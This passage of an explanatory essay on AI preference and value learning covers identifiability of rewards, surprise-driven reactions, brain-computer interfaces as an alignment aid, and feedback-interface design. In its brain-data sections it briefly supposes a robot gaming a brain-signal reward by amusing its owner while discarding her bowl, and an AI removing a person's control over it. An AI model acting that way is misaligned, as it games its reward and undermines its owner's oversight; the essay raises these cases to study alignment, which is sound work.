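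Choices may not even reveal what a person wants at the moment. Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that choosing something and preferring it are different things. He was criticizing the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people prefer from what they choose. A robot that relied on this theory would see its owner leave the last slice of cake to a guest and conclude that she doesn't want it, though she may want it very much and be leaving it out of politeness.

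People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. An owner who has only ever had clumsy robots may be content with one that breaks a plate a week. The bowl with the lead glaze is a simpler case, because learning one fact would change her mind. Her preferences about the phone and the plates probably don't depend on a single missing fact, so it is harder to predict what she would think on reflection.

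### Should AI systems aim at people's preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use such problems to argue against what they call the *preferentist* approach, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible. They argue that people's preferences derive from their values and reasons, and change with circumstances, learning and reflection. An assistant that serves someone for years would therefore have to choose between her preferences at different times, and those preferences give it no basis for choosing. Some of her preferences may also be morally unacceptable.

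One way to repair the approach is to aim at what a person would prefer if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works in the lead glaze example, but less well for the daughter, who may have no preference even with full information, or for anyone who could reach several different conclusions on reflection.

They propose instead that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. They still consider learning from preferences reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort.

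Defenders of stable preferences can build on this concession. Much of the evidence against them comes from choices that gave people little reason to prefer any option, such as identical stockings or bets with nearly equal average results. Someone who has bought the same bread for twenty years probably does prefer it. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings for differently worded requests that they considered equivalent, 71% of the pairs were within 15 points of each other. They also accept that people's judgements are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

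Defenders can also object that departing from stated preferences invites paternalism. If the robot may ignore what the owner asks for whenever it predicts that she would think differently on reflection, she has no simple way to correct a wrong prediction. The robot can treat her protest as another preference she would give up on reflection. If it misreads her current preferences, she can at least say or do something that reveals the mistake, but nobody can check its prediction against reflection she never carried out.

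Standards for assistants could limit this danger by requiring the robot to do as its owner asks in most private matters. But the owner would be only one of many people with a say in those standards. The negotiators would also have to rely on what people say they want, even though people may lack the words for it, mistake their own reasons or have unsettled views. They would have some advantages over someone choosing between pairs of answers, because they could take their time and challenge each other's reasons. Negotiated standards are therefore a plausible way to set limits on an assistant, but a poor substitute for asking its owner about personal preferences, such as how she likes her table laid.

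The phone is a harder case, even for a good human assistant. On Sunday the owner told the robot to keep it locked away, and on Tuesday she asks for it at dinner. If the robot refuses, it may be protecting her considered view from a craving or holding her to a rule she has since reconsidered. It can remind her of what she said on Sunday and ask whether she has changed her mind, but she will be answering when she wants the phone most.

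## Why the same reactions fit many different values

When a robot's owner asks it for her phone at dinner, she may value having the phone there and be acting sensibly, or she may value talking to her children and be giving in to a craving. If she would make the same requests either way, the robot could record them for ten years without learning which is true.

### Identifiability

A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one possible answer. If several answers would still fit, the quantity is only *partially identifiable*.

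The comparison model has this problem because the probability that the owner picks A over B depends only on her consistency b multiplied by the difference in reward. She picks A 73% of the time if b is 1 and the difference is 1, and also if b is 0.5 and the difference is 2. A thousand more answers would let the robot estimate that percentage more precisely, but it still couldn't tell whether she has a mild preference and chooses consistently or has a strong one and chooses erratically.

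This is often harmless, because if b is the same for every question, halving it and doubling all the differences leaves her ranking unchanged. But it matters when the robot adds up the family's rewards. If her husband prefers B by 1.5, the robot should choose B if she prefers A by 1, and A if she prefers it by 2.

The robot can't solve this by repeating the same question, but a different question can help. It could offer her a choice between A after a wait and B immediately, and lengthen the wait until she picks each half the time. If that happens at ten minutes, A's advantage over B is worth ten minutes of waiting to her. This holds whatever b is, because the difference in value between the two options is then zero, and b times zero is zero. The robot still has to find out how much ten minutes matter to her compared with how much they matter to her husband.

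### Values and the way people act on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) made a much more general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her rewards into actions, including all her biases. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. What a person does depends on her reward function and her planner together, and the robot observes only what she does.
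2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.
3. So even perfect knowledge of her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.
4. When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Here that means the planner and reward function that take the shortest computer program to write down.
5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
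6. The pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated.
7. So a preference for simplicity won't pick out the reasonable pair.

Step 2 can be proved in one line, because one possible planner produces the owner's behaviour whatever her rewards are. Watching her in more kitchens wouldn't help, because the same planner produces her behaviour in all of them.

For step 5, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd pairs. The owner might want nothing and act as she does anyway. She might want only to do exactly what she does. Or she might hate doing exactly what she does and always choose what she hates most. Any pair that fits must generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the simplest program that does so. Each absurd pair is only slightly more complex than that program. All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but none would help a robot decide whether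 to bring the phone.

Step 6 is the weakest and is presented as a conjecture. The reasoning is that a sensible account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much of each price was bias.

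A critic can reply that the reasonable pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the owner's behaviour, since her behaviour is complicated too. Physicists still use simplicity as a guide to the laws of nature, even though one could write down the history of the universe as a single law stating that exactly those events happen.

This is a good objection to step 6, but it doesn't deal with the mirror image of the reasonable pair. Suppose the owner wants to keep her bowl and acts sensibly. Her behaviour would be the same if she wanted it smashed but always did the opposite of what she wanted. Turning one account into the other takes only two minus signs, one on what she wants and one on how she acts on it, so simplicity can hardly favour either. The robot therefore needs at least one assumption that it can't get from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann call these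 *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

A mirror-image ranking can also arise in practical software. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns from several raters and gives each one a trust score. The score can be negative, so the software can also learn from someone who reliably picks the worse option. But if the whole ranking and the sign of every trust score are reversed, they fit the raters' answers just as well. Whether training finds the right ranking depends on the starting point and on having a reliable majority of raters.

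### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Even a robot that knew exactly how a person's choices depend on her rewards would face some ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain uncertain with unlimited data of different kinds. These are some of their results, in simplified form:

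| Kind of feedback | What it can never reveal |
|---|---|
| Comparisons without errors | The overall scale of the rewards, and in some tasks anything beyond their order |
| Comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, with errors that follow the comparison model and a known b | Rewards for things that can't happen |
| The same, but only for complete episodes | Also how the reward is spread over the steps, and rewards for situations that never arise |
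| Watching someone who always acts optimally | How much worse the other actions are |

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than one who doesn't. An owner who never errs picks the shelf over the bin every time, whether the difference in reward is 1 or 100. If an owner picks the shelf 73% of the time, the robot can infer that the difference is 1, but only if it already knows from another source that b is 1.

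Some of the ambiguity doesn't matter. One reward function might give three points when the bowl reaches the shelf. Another might give the same three points, but also add one point when the robot picks the bowl up and subtract it when the robot lets go. If rewards aren't discounted for delay, every complete episode has the same total under both, so the robot should behave the same way. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as a problem only if the remaining reward functions would lead to different results in the intended use.

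This ambiguity can become a problem when the robot's environment changes. Suppose the owner often puts bowls on a drying rack, where half of them end up upright and half upside down. Her behaviour depends only on the average reward of using the rack. If that average is 2, upright bowls could be worth 4 and upside-down ones 0, or the other way round. On a new rack that keeps every bowl upright, the same action would be worth either 4 or 0, and the robot can't tell which from what it has watched. Skalse and colleagues prove that where actions have different consequences in the new environment, rewards learned from demonstrations could give those actions almost any value. In this case, the robot could ask the owner which way up she likes her bowls.

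Economists have a similar result for choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that how often people choose each option reveals only the differences between the options' values. If the owner always prefers the bowl on the shelf to the bowl on the table, she may like both places or dislike both.

### Reactions that track surprise

That hope fails if people react to the gap between what happened and what they expected. Suppose the reaction equals the value of the outcome minus the expected value, with smiles above zero and frowns below it:

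| Situation | Expected | Outcome | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good robot, ordinary day | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Good robot, worse day | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Poor robot, better day | 1 | 2 | +1 |

A person frowns at an outcome worth 4, smiles at the poor robot's better day, which is worth 2, and doesn't react to the reliably good robot. A decoder that treated reactions as rewards would rate the poor robot's better day highest, although it is the worst of the three outcomes.

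Expectations also change. Suppose that after each day's work the owner's expectation moves halfway towards what she got. If she starts out expecting 0 and the robot delivers 6 every day, her reactions are 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. They add up to 12 at most, however long the robot works. She would react the same way if her expectation stayed at 0 while the robot's work got worse, from 6 to 3 to 1.5.

If the robot knew how her expectations changed, it could correct for this by adding each day's expectation back to her reaction. If it misjudged what she expected at the start, all its estimates would shift by the same amount and their ranking would stay the same. But if it misjudged how fast she adapts, steady work could look like a decline.

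The best evidence that feelings work this way comes from self-reports. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes experiments by Rutledge and colleagues in which people rated their happiness while gambling. Their ratings rose when they won more than expected and fell when they won less. The review *Mood as Representation of Momentum* also attributes mood to the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes.

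The evidence from faces is more mixed. *Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task* measured activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown. Activity was higher after worse outcomes, and also when the gamble the person had passed up would have paid more. So the same result can draw a stronger or weaker frown depending on what people compare it with. But the outcome itself also mattered, and the comparison was with a missed alternative rather than an expectation. Activity in the muscle used for smiling didn't change reliably with either the outcome or the missed alternative.

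Some brain responses also depend on what a person expected. *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility* found that, across four kinds of trial, an EEG response to feedback was larger when the gap between outcome and expectation was larger. *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* links brain responses to how surprising an outcome is, for both money and painful shocks. A decoder trained on such a response might give the same output for a pleasant surprise and an unpleasant one.

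ErrPs, the brain responses to perceived errors, seem to occur even when the error is small and does no harm. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng in which people guessed whether a robot would turn its head left, right or up. The robot then moved at random, and software used the EEG to detect whether the movement matched the guess, with 69% accuracy.

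This suggests that ErrPs can occur when an expectation fails, but it doesn't show that they are unaffected by how bad the outcome is. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies with average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. In most of these studies, the researchers made the robot behave unexpectedly, so its errors were also surprises. To separate the effects of error and surprise, someone would have to test mistakes that people expect and surprises that they like.

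### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The usual way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the possibility that a bowl's owner wants it smashed but always acts against her own wishes. The assumption is mild for everyday tasks. For example, someone who walks round a puddle probably doesn't want wet feet.

Most software, however, assumes more than that, such as the same b for every question. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows how this assumption can reverse a ranking. Suppose three clips are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the owner. The clips worth 1 and 0 show the kitchen from the same angle, so she easily sees which is better and picks it 88% of the time. The best clip shows the kitchen from another angle, and she picks it over each of the others only 60% of the time.

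She is right more often than not about every pair. But a reward model that assumes a single b gives the best clip a reward of about 0.98 and the middle one about 1.11, with the worst set at 0. The middle clip scores highest because she chose it over the worst clip so consistently, and the model attributes this to the clip's quality instead of to the camera angle. More answers would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order. Xing points out that a preference can look weak because two options are nearly equal or because an important difference is hard to see, such as a subtle mistake in a chatbot's fluent answer.

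Xing also tested whether one score per AI model could explain 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. If it could, model A's lead over B plus B's lead over C would equal A's lead over C, apart from chance. In the data, 4.2% of the voting pattern broke this rule, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (p = 0.008). So the single-score model is probably wrong, but not by much. The result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many people and questions, which could produce the same pattern without any lapses of attention.

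Lindner and El-Assady call for more realistic models of the person, but expect them to make learning harder. If the robot allows b to differ between questions, the owner's answers fit more reward functions, but if it holds b fixed, it may become confident in the wrong one. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

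### Combining several kinds of feedback

Another response is to collect different kinds of evidence. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as the set of reward functions that fit it. Combining feedback keeps only the functions that appear in every set. The question about the upright bowl likewise excludes reward functions that the owner's behaviour had left open. But if the robot misinterprets one signal and wrongly excludes the true reward function, no later signal can restore it.

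Jeon and colleagues use probabilities, which is more forgiving. For each signal, the robot calculates how likely the person was to give it under each possible reward function, and multiplies the results:

P(all signals | rewards) = P(signal 1 | rewards) × P(signal 2 | rewards) × …

In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. They also suggest learning from which kind of feedback a person chooses. If the owner hits the off switch when she could have corrected the robot by voice, she presumably preferred stopping it to correcting it.

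The method requires the robot to know what else the person could have done, what each of those options would have meant, and how consistently she chooses. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that a demonstration may have infinitely many alternatives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) combines feedback from several environments, which Skalse and colleagues had suggested as a way to reduce ambiguity, but it uses the same model of approximately rational choice.

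Multiplying also assumes that the signals are independent given the rewards. Suppose the owner's click and her frown each triple the odds that she dislikes what the robot did. Starting from even odds, the robot gets 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both came from the same false expectation, the frown adds no evidence beyond the click, and the odds should be 3 to 1, or 75%.

Response times are a promising addition because they can help separate how strongly people prefer something from how consistently they choose it. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people picked which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to the difference as others'. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice provided almost no information about the size of the difference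 (0.0001 bits), while the time it took provided 0.035 bits. That is still very little, and the task didn't involve anyone's values. A quick click on an AI's answer might mean that the choice was easy, or that the person didn't read the answer.

No combination of signals completely avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because speaking, clicking and frowning are all behaviour. When the owner says "I want to keep the bowl", the robot still has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Few people would object to that assumption, but the robot can't derive it from her words.

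### What a pretrained model already knows

Large language models may have learned many such assumptions from text. People often write about why others act as they do, and their novels, complaints and advice columns contain many examples of someone wanting one thing and doing another. A model trained on this text is therefore unlikely to infer that the owner secretly wants her bowl smashed. Learning the assumptions from text seems the most practical reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, and it is compatible with their conclusion because the assumptions come from other people's judgements, not from the owner's behaviour.

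It requires that the judgements in the text are sound and apply to this owner, and that the system uses them to decide what to do for her, not just to predict what she will do next. People don't always agree on such judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational.

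When two explanations predict the same behaviour, the data can't correct the model's initial estimate of which is more likely. Suppose that, from what it has read, the robot estimates that the owner's request for her phone is nine times as likely to reflect a craving as her values. If both explanations make the request equally likely every evening, the odds will still be 9 to 1 after a thousand dinners.

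## Whether a faster link to the brain would solve the problem

A robot may be unable to tell from its owner's behaviour whether she asks for her phone because of her values or a craving. A recording of her brain might show which, if values and cravings produce different brain activity. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, makes the broader claim that people communicate too slowly to tell AI systems what they want, and that a faster link to the brain would help align AI with people.

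### The bandwidth argument

Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on a website that collects Musk's statements, traces the argument for a faster link to 2016, when he said that people are "bandwidth limited". In August 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. Because an AI can communicate at terabits per second, he compared an AI talking to a person with a person talking to a tree, which can't tell anyone what it wants. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)* quotes his conclusion that a much higher output rate could better align "collective human will" with AI.

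Musk repeated the argument on Chinese state television in September 2026. According to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he put peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits per second and admitted that current implants fall far short of the link he has in mind.

That peak is ten times the rate Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, but his daily average fits their estimate, because someone who typed at 10 bits per second for two hours and sent nothing for the rest of the day would average about 0.8 bits per second over 24 hours. The average is low partly because people sleep, listen and often have nothing to send, and a faster device wouldn't change that.

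The blogger Tim Urban wrote the best-known case for Neuralink in 2017. In a passage that niplav quotes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, Urban describes an AI that would feel like part of the person's own mind. When it solved a problem, she would feel that she had solved it, and disagreeing with it would feel like arguing with herself.

Musk now has a competitor, Merge Labs, which was announced in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes brain-computer interfaces as a more direct way for people to express what they intend, but doesn't claim that they would make AI safe. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the founders say they want to reach many more neurons than today's implants do, without pushing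 electrodes into the brain. They plan to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, and to make that activity easier to detect by adding proteins to the neurons. Most of this technology doesn't exist yet in a form that doctors could use.

### Enhancing people, merging with AI and supplying data

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three aims that people often run together when they discuss brain implants and AI.

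One proposed use of brain implants is to enhance people, for example by giving them a better memory. In *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, Olson (2026) describes Musk's hope that implants will let people keep pace with superintelligent AI. She also reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on such AI, wants to put off having children until implants can make them more intelligent. But niplav points out that researchers who make AI more powerful could use the same implants as those who try to make it safe, so the implants wouldn't necessarily speed up safety research more than other AI research.

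Another aim is to merge people with AI. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk warns that people could end up like the other primates, confined to small habitats by a more intelligent species. niplav found no clear explanation of how a merger would work. An AI whose goals differed from the person's would have a reason to remove her control over it, and an implant that could also stimulate her brain would make that easier. Carl Shulman, a researcher, objects in a comment on niplav's post that the plan requires an aligned AI to merge with, and anyone who had one would already have solved the problem.

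The third, more modest aim is only to record brain activity with an implant or scanner, so that AI systems can use the recordings to learn what people want. This avoids the danger of an AI stimulating the brain, and it is the aim relevant to the robot and its owner. Progress towards one aim needn't help with the others. An implant that improved the owner's memory might help her remember where each of her bowls came from, but the robot would learn nothing from it.

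As a claim about data, the bandwidth argument has five premises:

1. People express their judgements slowly because fingers and voices are slow.
2. The brain holds more information about those judgements than people can express.
3. A device could decode this information.
4. What the device decodes is what people value.
5. An AI that had this information would act on it.

### Whether fingers and voices are the limit

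Zheng and Meister call the belief behind the first premise the "Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second. They suggest this makes her feel as if she could have all of them at once, when she can only have them one after another. They predict that even through an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

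Paradromics, itself a maker of brain implants, argues that the body could express more information than the mind can supply. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions, and someone records them 10 times a second, describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second. The true figure is lower because joints don't move independently, but it could be much lower and still exceed the 10 bits per second estimated for the mind. As a test, the company suggests trying to write a different sentence with each hand while talking.

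A shorter delay isn't the same as a higher bandwidth. If an implant delivers each of the owner's decisions a tenth of a second sooner, she can stop the robot earlier, but she doesn't make any more decisions. This distinction matters for cursor results that seem to show a faster link would solve the problem. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reports that Neuralink trained a decoder on 50,000 hours of brain signals and that its cursor is now faster than that of healthy people. Musk predicted in 2024 that within a year or two someone with an implant would beat professional gamers because of a shorter reaction time (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a*).

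Zheng and Meister's prediction is persuasive for judgements that people form and send deliberately, although, as Jiang noted, every measurement so far comes from people acting through their bodies. The prediction doesn't rule out recording reactions that people never try to send, so supporters of brain data can give up the first premise and rely on the second.

### Reactions that people can't report

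The brain carries more than 10 bits per second of some kind of information. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about that much. An implant recording 2,560 such neurons would collect about 25,600 bits per second if the neurons were all independent. But if they control the lips and tongue, all those bits could be about mouth movements, and none about whether the owner minds losing her bowl.

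In reply to Long, Steven Byrnes, who researches neuroscience and AI safety, gave a reason to expect useful information as well. He suggested that the brain rates the same thing on many scales at once. A joke might get 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for cringe, 1 for grossness, 7 for funniness and 2 for excitement. Nobody can introspect on 15 such scales at once, but Byrnes was confident that the ratings exist.

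One rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, so 15 independent ratings could carry up to 50. They would carry much less if they were correlated, for example if people always disapproved of whatever they found gross. At 10 bits per second, a person who knew the ratings could send all 50 bits in five seconds. Byrnes's suggestion gives the best reason for recording the brain, because people can't report reactions they can't observe, however fast they type.

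Still, people can report some of these reactions when asked about them one at a time, as viewers did in the large study of reactions to videos. A questionnaire might capture part of what Byrnes wanted to read from the brain, though it would take the viewer time. He doubted that implants were the best tool, because several of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain, and he wondered whether skin conductance or fleeting facial expressions would work better. He had no opinion on whether 15 scales would help with alignment more than a single approval scale.

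### Three uses for brain data

Long collected several ways to use such recordings, mostly from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

The simplest use of a faster link is to provide a richer approval signal. In *debate*, one proposed way of supervising AI, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. A recording of her brain activity as she listened might also reveal that she found the winner's second argument weak, and training could use this.

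Brain recordings could also help train models to imitate people. Developers already train language models to reproduce sentences that people wrote. They could train a model to reproduce part of the writer's brain activity too, or give it the recording as an extra input while it learns to reproduce the sentences. The hope is that the model would reason more like a person, instead of producing the same sentences through a process unlike human reasoning. This would require recordings that reflect the writer's reasoning. A model trained on recordings from the part of the brain that moves her fingers might only learn how she types.

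The third use is value learning, in which brain data would help narrow down the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because combinations of rewards and biases that produce the same behaviour might still produce different brain activity. If the owner compared two plates before choosing one, a recording might rule out the theory that she always takes whatever is on the right. But no recording can establish which of her brain processes count as values and which as biases, so someone would still have to decide.

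Long asked whether any of this would be significantly better than having people rate things from 1 to 10. A decoder that correctly distinguished approval from disapproval 80% of the time would need at least 12 reactions to match the 3.3 bits of information in one perfect rating. But real ratings are far from perfect, and the decoder could collect reactions all day without interrupting anyone.

Hubinger proposed estimating how much meaningful data, excluding noise, a person produces in 30 minutes with a brain recorder and how much by typing. At 10 bits per second, typing yields at most 18,000 bits. For training, a better test would be to build one reward model from a person's ratings and another from her ratings plus her brain recordings, then see which better predicts her later choices. The experiments with robot arms and error-related potentials don't answer Long's question, because they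 didn't compare brain signals with anyone's ratings.

### Decoding values instead of commands

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain implants, compares today's speech decoders to a repair of the broken wire between intention and action that leaves the patient's private thoughts untouched. Neuralink's link to AI works the same way. In *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, Губайловский describes a trial participant who called up the AI agent Grok by thought and gave it a task. Grok received an explicit instruction, much as it would have from a keyboard.

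Merge Labs may eventually reach the regions that matter for evaluation. One of its founders told Core Memory that ultrasound can image much of the brain at a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre. A two-millimetre cube in an fMRI scan would hold 8,000 cubes of that width. But finer images don't show what the activity means. Long suggested calibrating the signals one at a time, by showing someone things that are gross, funny or embarrassing and matching the recordings to what she reports.

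A decoder calibrated on her reports learns to predict what she would have said, including her mistakes. It could save her the trouble of answering, but nobody could check its output against her reports in the cases that make Byrnes's suggestion attractive, where she can't report her reaction. Researchers could partly test it against her later behaviour, for instance by checking whether a decoded dislike of a mug predicts that she stops using it, but they would then be working out her values from her behaviour again.

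Using a faster link to learn people's values would also conflict with mental privacy. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that regulators restrict commercial implants to the parts of the brain that produce movement, unless the patient consents to broader recording. This rule would protect private thoughts by preventing implants from recording most of the data that value learning needs.

Even a perfect reading of the owner's brain at dinner might show only that she badly wants her phone. A device she wore all evening might also detect regret at bedtime that she never mentions to the robot. That would be better evidence than anything the robot can see at the table, but regret can be mistaken too, and the device can't read a preference she hasn't formed yet. Musk's "collective human will" adds another difficulty. If her husband wants the phone left in the hall, a robot with a faster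 link to both of them only learns sooner that they disagree.

### Whether the AI would act on what it learned

Musk's argument assumes that the AI wants to help. In his 2026 interview, he said communication would be too slow even if AI were friendly and willing to serve people, according to 快科技. More information would help a robot that threw out the bowl because it didn't know its owner wanted to keep it. But a robot that cared only about a clear kitchen might use the same information to throw out the bowl when its owner wasn't looking.

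Developers could respond by using brain signals as the reward, so that the system has a reason to take them into account. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists this among six groups of ideas from a two-hour meeting of 16 researchers. One version would measure the well-being of large numbers of people, and another would let an AI test how people react to actions it is considering. But a system trained this way is rewarded whenever the signal improves, whatever the cause. The robot could throw out the bowl and still earn a reward by telling a joke while doing it. More accurate decoding wouldn't remove this incentive, because the owner really would be amused.

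The participants expected the ideas with the greatest potential benefit to be the least feasible and to take the longest. Their rankings were quick guesses, but their concern about timing is reasonable. Implants need surgery, safety trials and regulatory approval, while AI developers can release new software within months. Alex Blania, another founder of Merge Labs, also expects its work to take many years.

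### A constant-factor gain

niplav argues that even a working link would only speed up things people can already do with a keyboard, such as rating an AI's behaviour or inspecting its workings. If an implant makes people twice as effective at supervising AI, its benefit disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. By Musk's figures, an AI would still be 100 million times faster than people using a link 100 times faster than their current peak. If AI systems doubled in speed every year, a tenfold improvement in people's speed would offset just over three years of that growth.

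niplav grants that a large enough increase in speed can make a difference in kind. If the robot needs one second to drop the bowl and the owner needs 1.2 seconds to stop it, halving her delay saves the bowl. But the next robot may need only half a second.

A stronger reply is that the AI's speed may not matter. The owner's ranking of 20 features contains 61 bits however fast the robot is, so her link doesn't have to match the robot's speed. However, this also weakens the case for an implant, because she can supply those 61 bits in about half an hour through ordinary comparisons. An implant would help most if the robot needed a large but fixed amount of information. A million bits would take her 28 hours to send at 10 bits per second, and less than three hours at 100. If the robot needed her judgement on every new action, the information she had to send would grow with the robot's speed, and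 she would fall behind with either link.

The objection is weakest against Byrnes's suggestion, since people can't type reactions they can't observe. Recording those reactions would provide a new kind of evidence, not just the same evidence faster. niplav raised their estimate of the value of brain-computer interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still didn't consider it a serious approach.

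## How the design of feedback interfaces limits what an AI learns

Developers can also learn more from a person by changing the interface through which she gives feedback, which is cheaper than an implant and needs no surgery. The interface determines what she sees, which answers she can give and when the software prompts her. A poor choice about any of these can prevent developers from getting information that she has and would willingly give.

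### Two summaries of a medical report

Suppose the robot's owner asks an AI assistant to summarise a medical report, and it offers her two versions. Summary A is accurate but full of technical terms. Summary B is easy to read, but it tells her to take her new tablets twice a day when the report says once. She can click on A or B.

She compares both with the report, notices the mistake and picks A. What she really wants is a summary as accurate as A and as readable as B, but there is no button for that. Her one-bit click leaves out her reason, and three quite different people could have made it:

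| What she cares about | Value of accuracy | Value of readability | A's lead over B | Gain from making A readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Technical language | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A's lead is the same for all three, so the assistant can't learn from clicks on pairs like this one whether to write A in plainer language. It would learn this much faster from a choice between two accurate summaries, one of them easier to read.

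The other two design choices can reverse her answer. If the screen shows the summaries without the report, she can't notice the wrong dose and will probably pick B. If the software asks her right after she reads the summaries, she may still be pleased with B, but a week later, after her pharmacist has corrected the dose, she would pick A.

### What each format adds and costs

Other formats would let her say more, at a price:

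| Format | What it could add | Cost or likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A is better overall | She has to read two texts and can't give a reason |
| Rating | Whether A is good or merely better than B | She may use the scale differently from day to day |
| Marks on parts of an answer | Which sentence has the wrong dose | She has to find it, and may leave other mistakes unmarked |
| Questions about features | A wins on accuracy, B on readability | More questions, about features the designer chose |
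| A sentence | "A's facts in B's words" | She has to type, and software has to interpret it |
| Physical correction (of a robot) | What to do instead | One push changes several things at once |
| Response time | Perhaps how close the decision was | No effort, but reading and interruptions also take time |

If a summary has 12 sentences and exactly one is wrong, a reviewer who marks the wrong one can convey up to log2 12, or about 3.6, bits of information. The unmarked sentences are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have approved of them or skipped them.

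Response times have the opposite problem. They take no extra effort from her, but it is hard to separate the time she spends deciding from the rest of the delay. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing analysed, people could take in both options at a glance. With two medical summaries, most of the delay would be reading time, and a slow answer might only mean that summary A was long.

Rankings provide more information for the same amount of reading. The developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had people rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers implies 36 pairwise comparisons but contains at most log2(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from others. Shi (2026) notes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that the developers processed all the comparisons from one ranking together because treating them as separate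 evidence had led to overfitting.

Ratings can show that two answers are both bad, which a comparison can't. But developers can't treat ratings and comparisons as two measurements of the same thing. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, gamblers chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported a similar conflict for AI answers, with preferences inferred from ratings disagreeing with those from comparisons about 60% of the time. Annotators tended to give denser answers higher ratings but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers directly. Some disagreement is expected because two answers can get the same score on a coarse scale even if a person would choose one over the other. The remaining disagreement means that a developer's choice of format also influences which qualities the AI learns to produce.

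Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes an intermediate format, an interface on which people choose the option they prefer and indicate how much more they like it. His group had already found that an "about the same" button made comparisons easier for people and more informative for the robot.

### Asking which features matter

To find out why someone prefers an option, software can ask about its features one by one. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this with 36 people who compared mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, weight and smell. Everyone received formulas for how tasty each feature made a mushroom and answered 30 questions. Twelve people only picked the better mushroom. Another twelve also judged each feature separately. The remaining twelve did both and described in words which features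 mattered.

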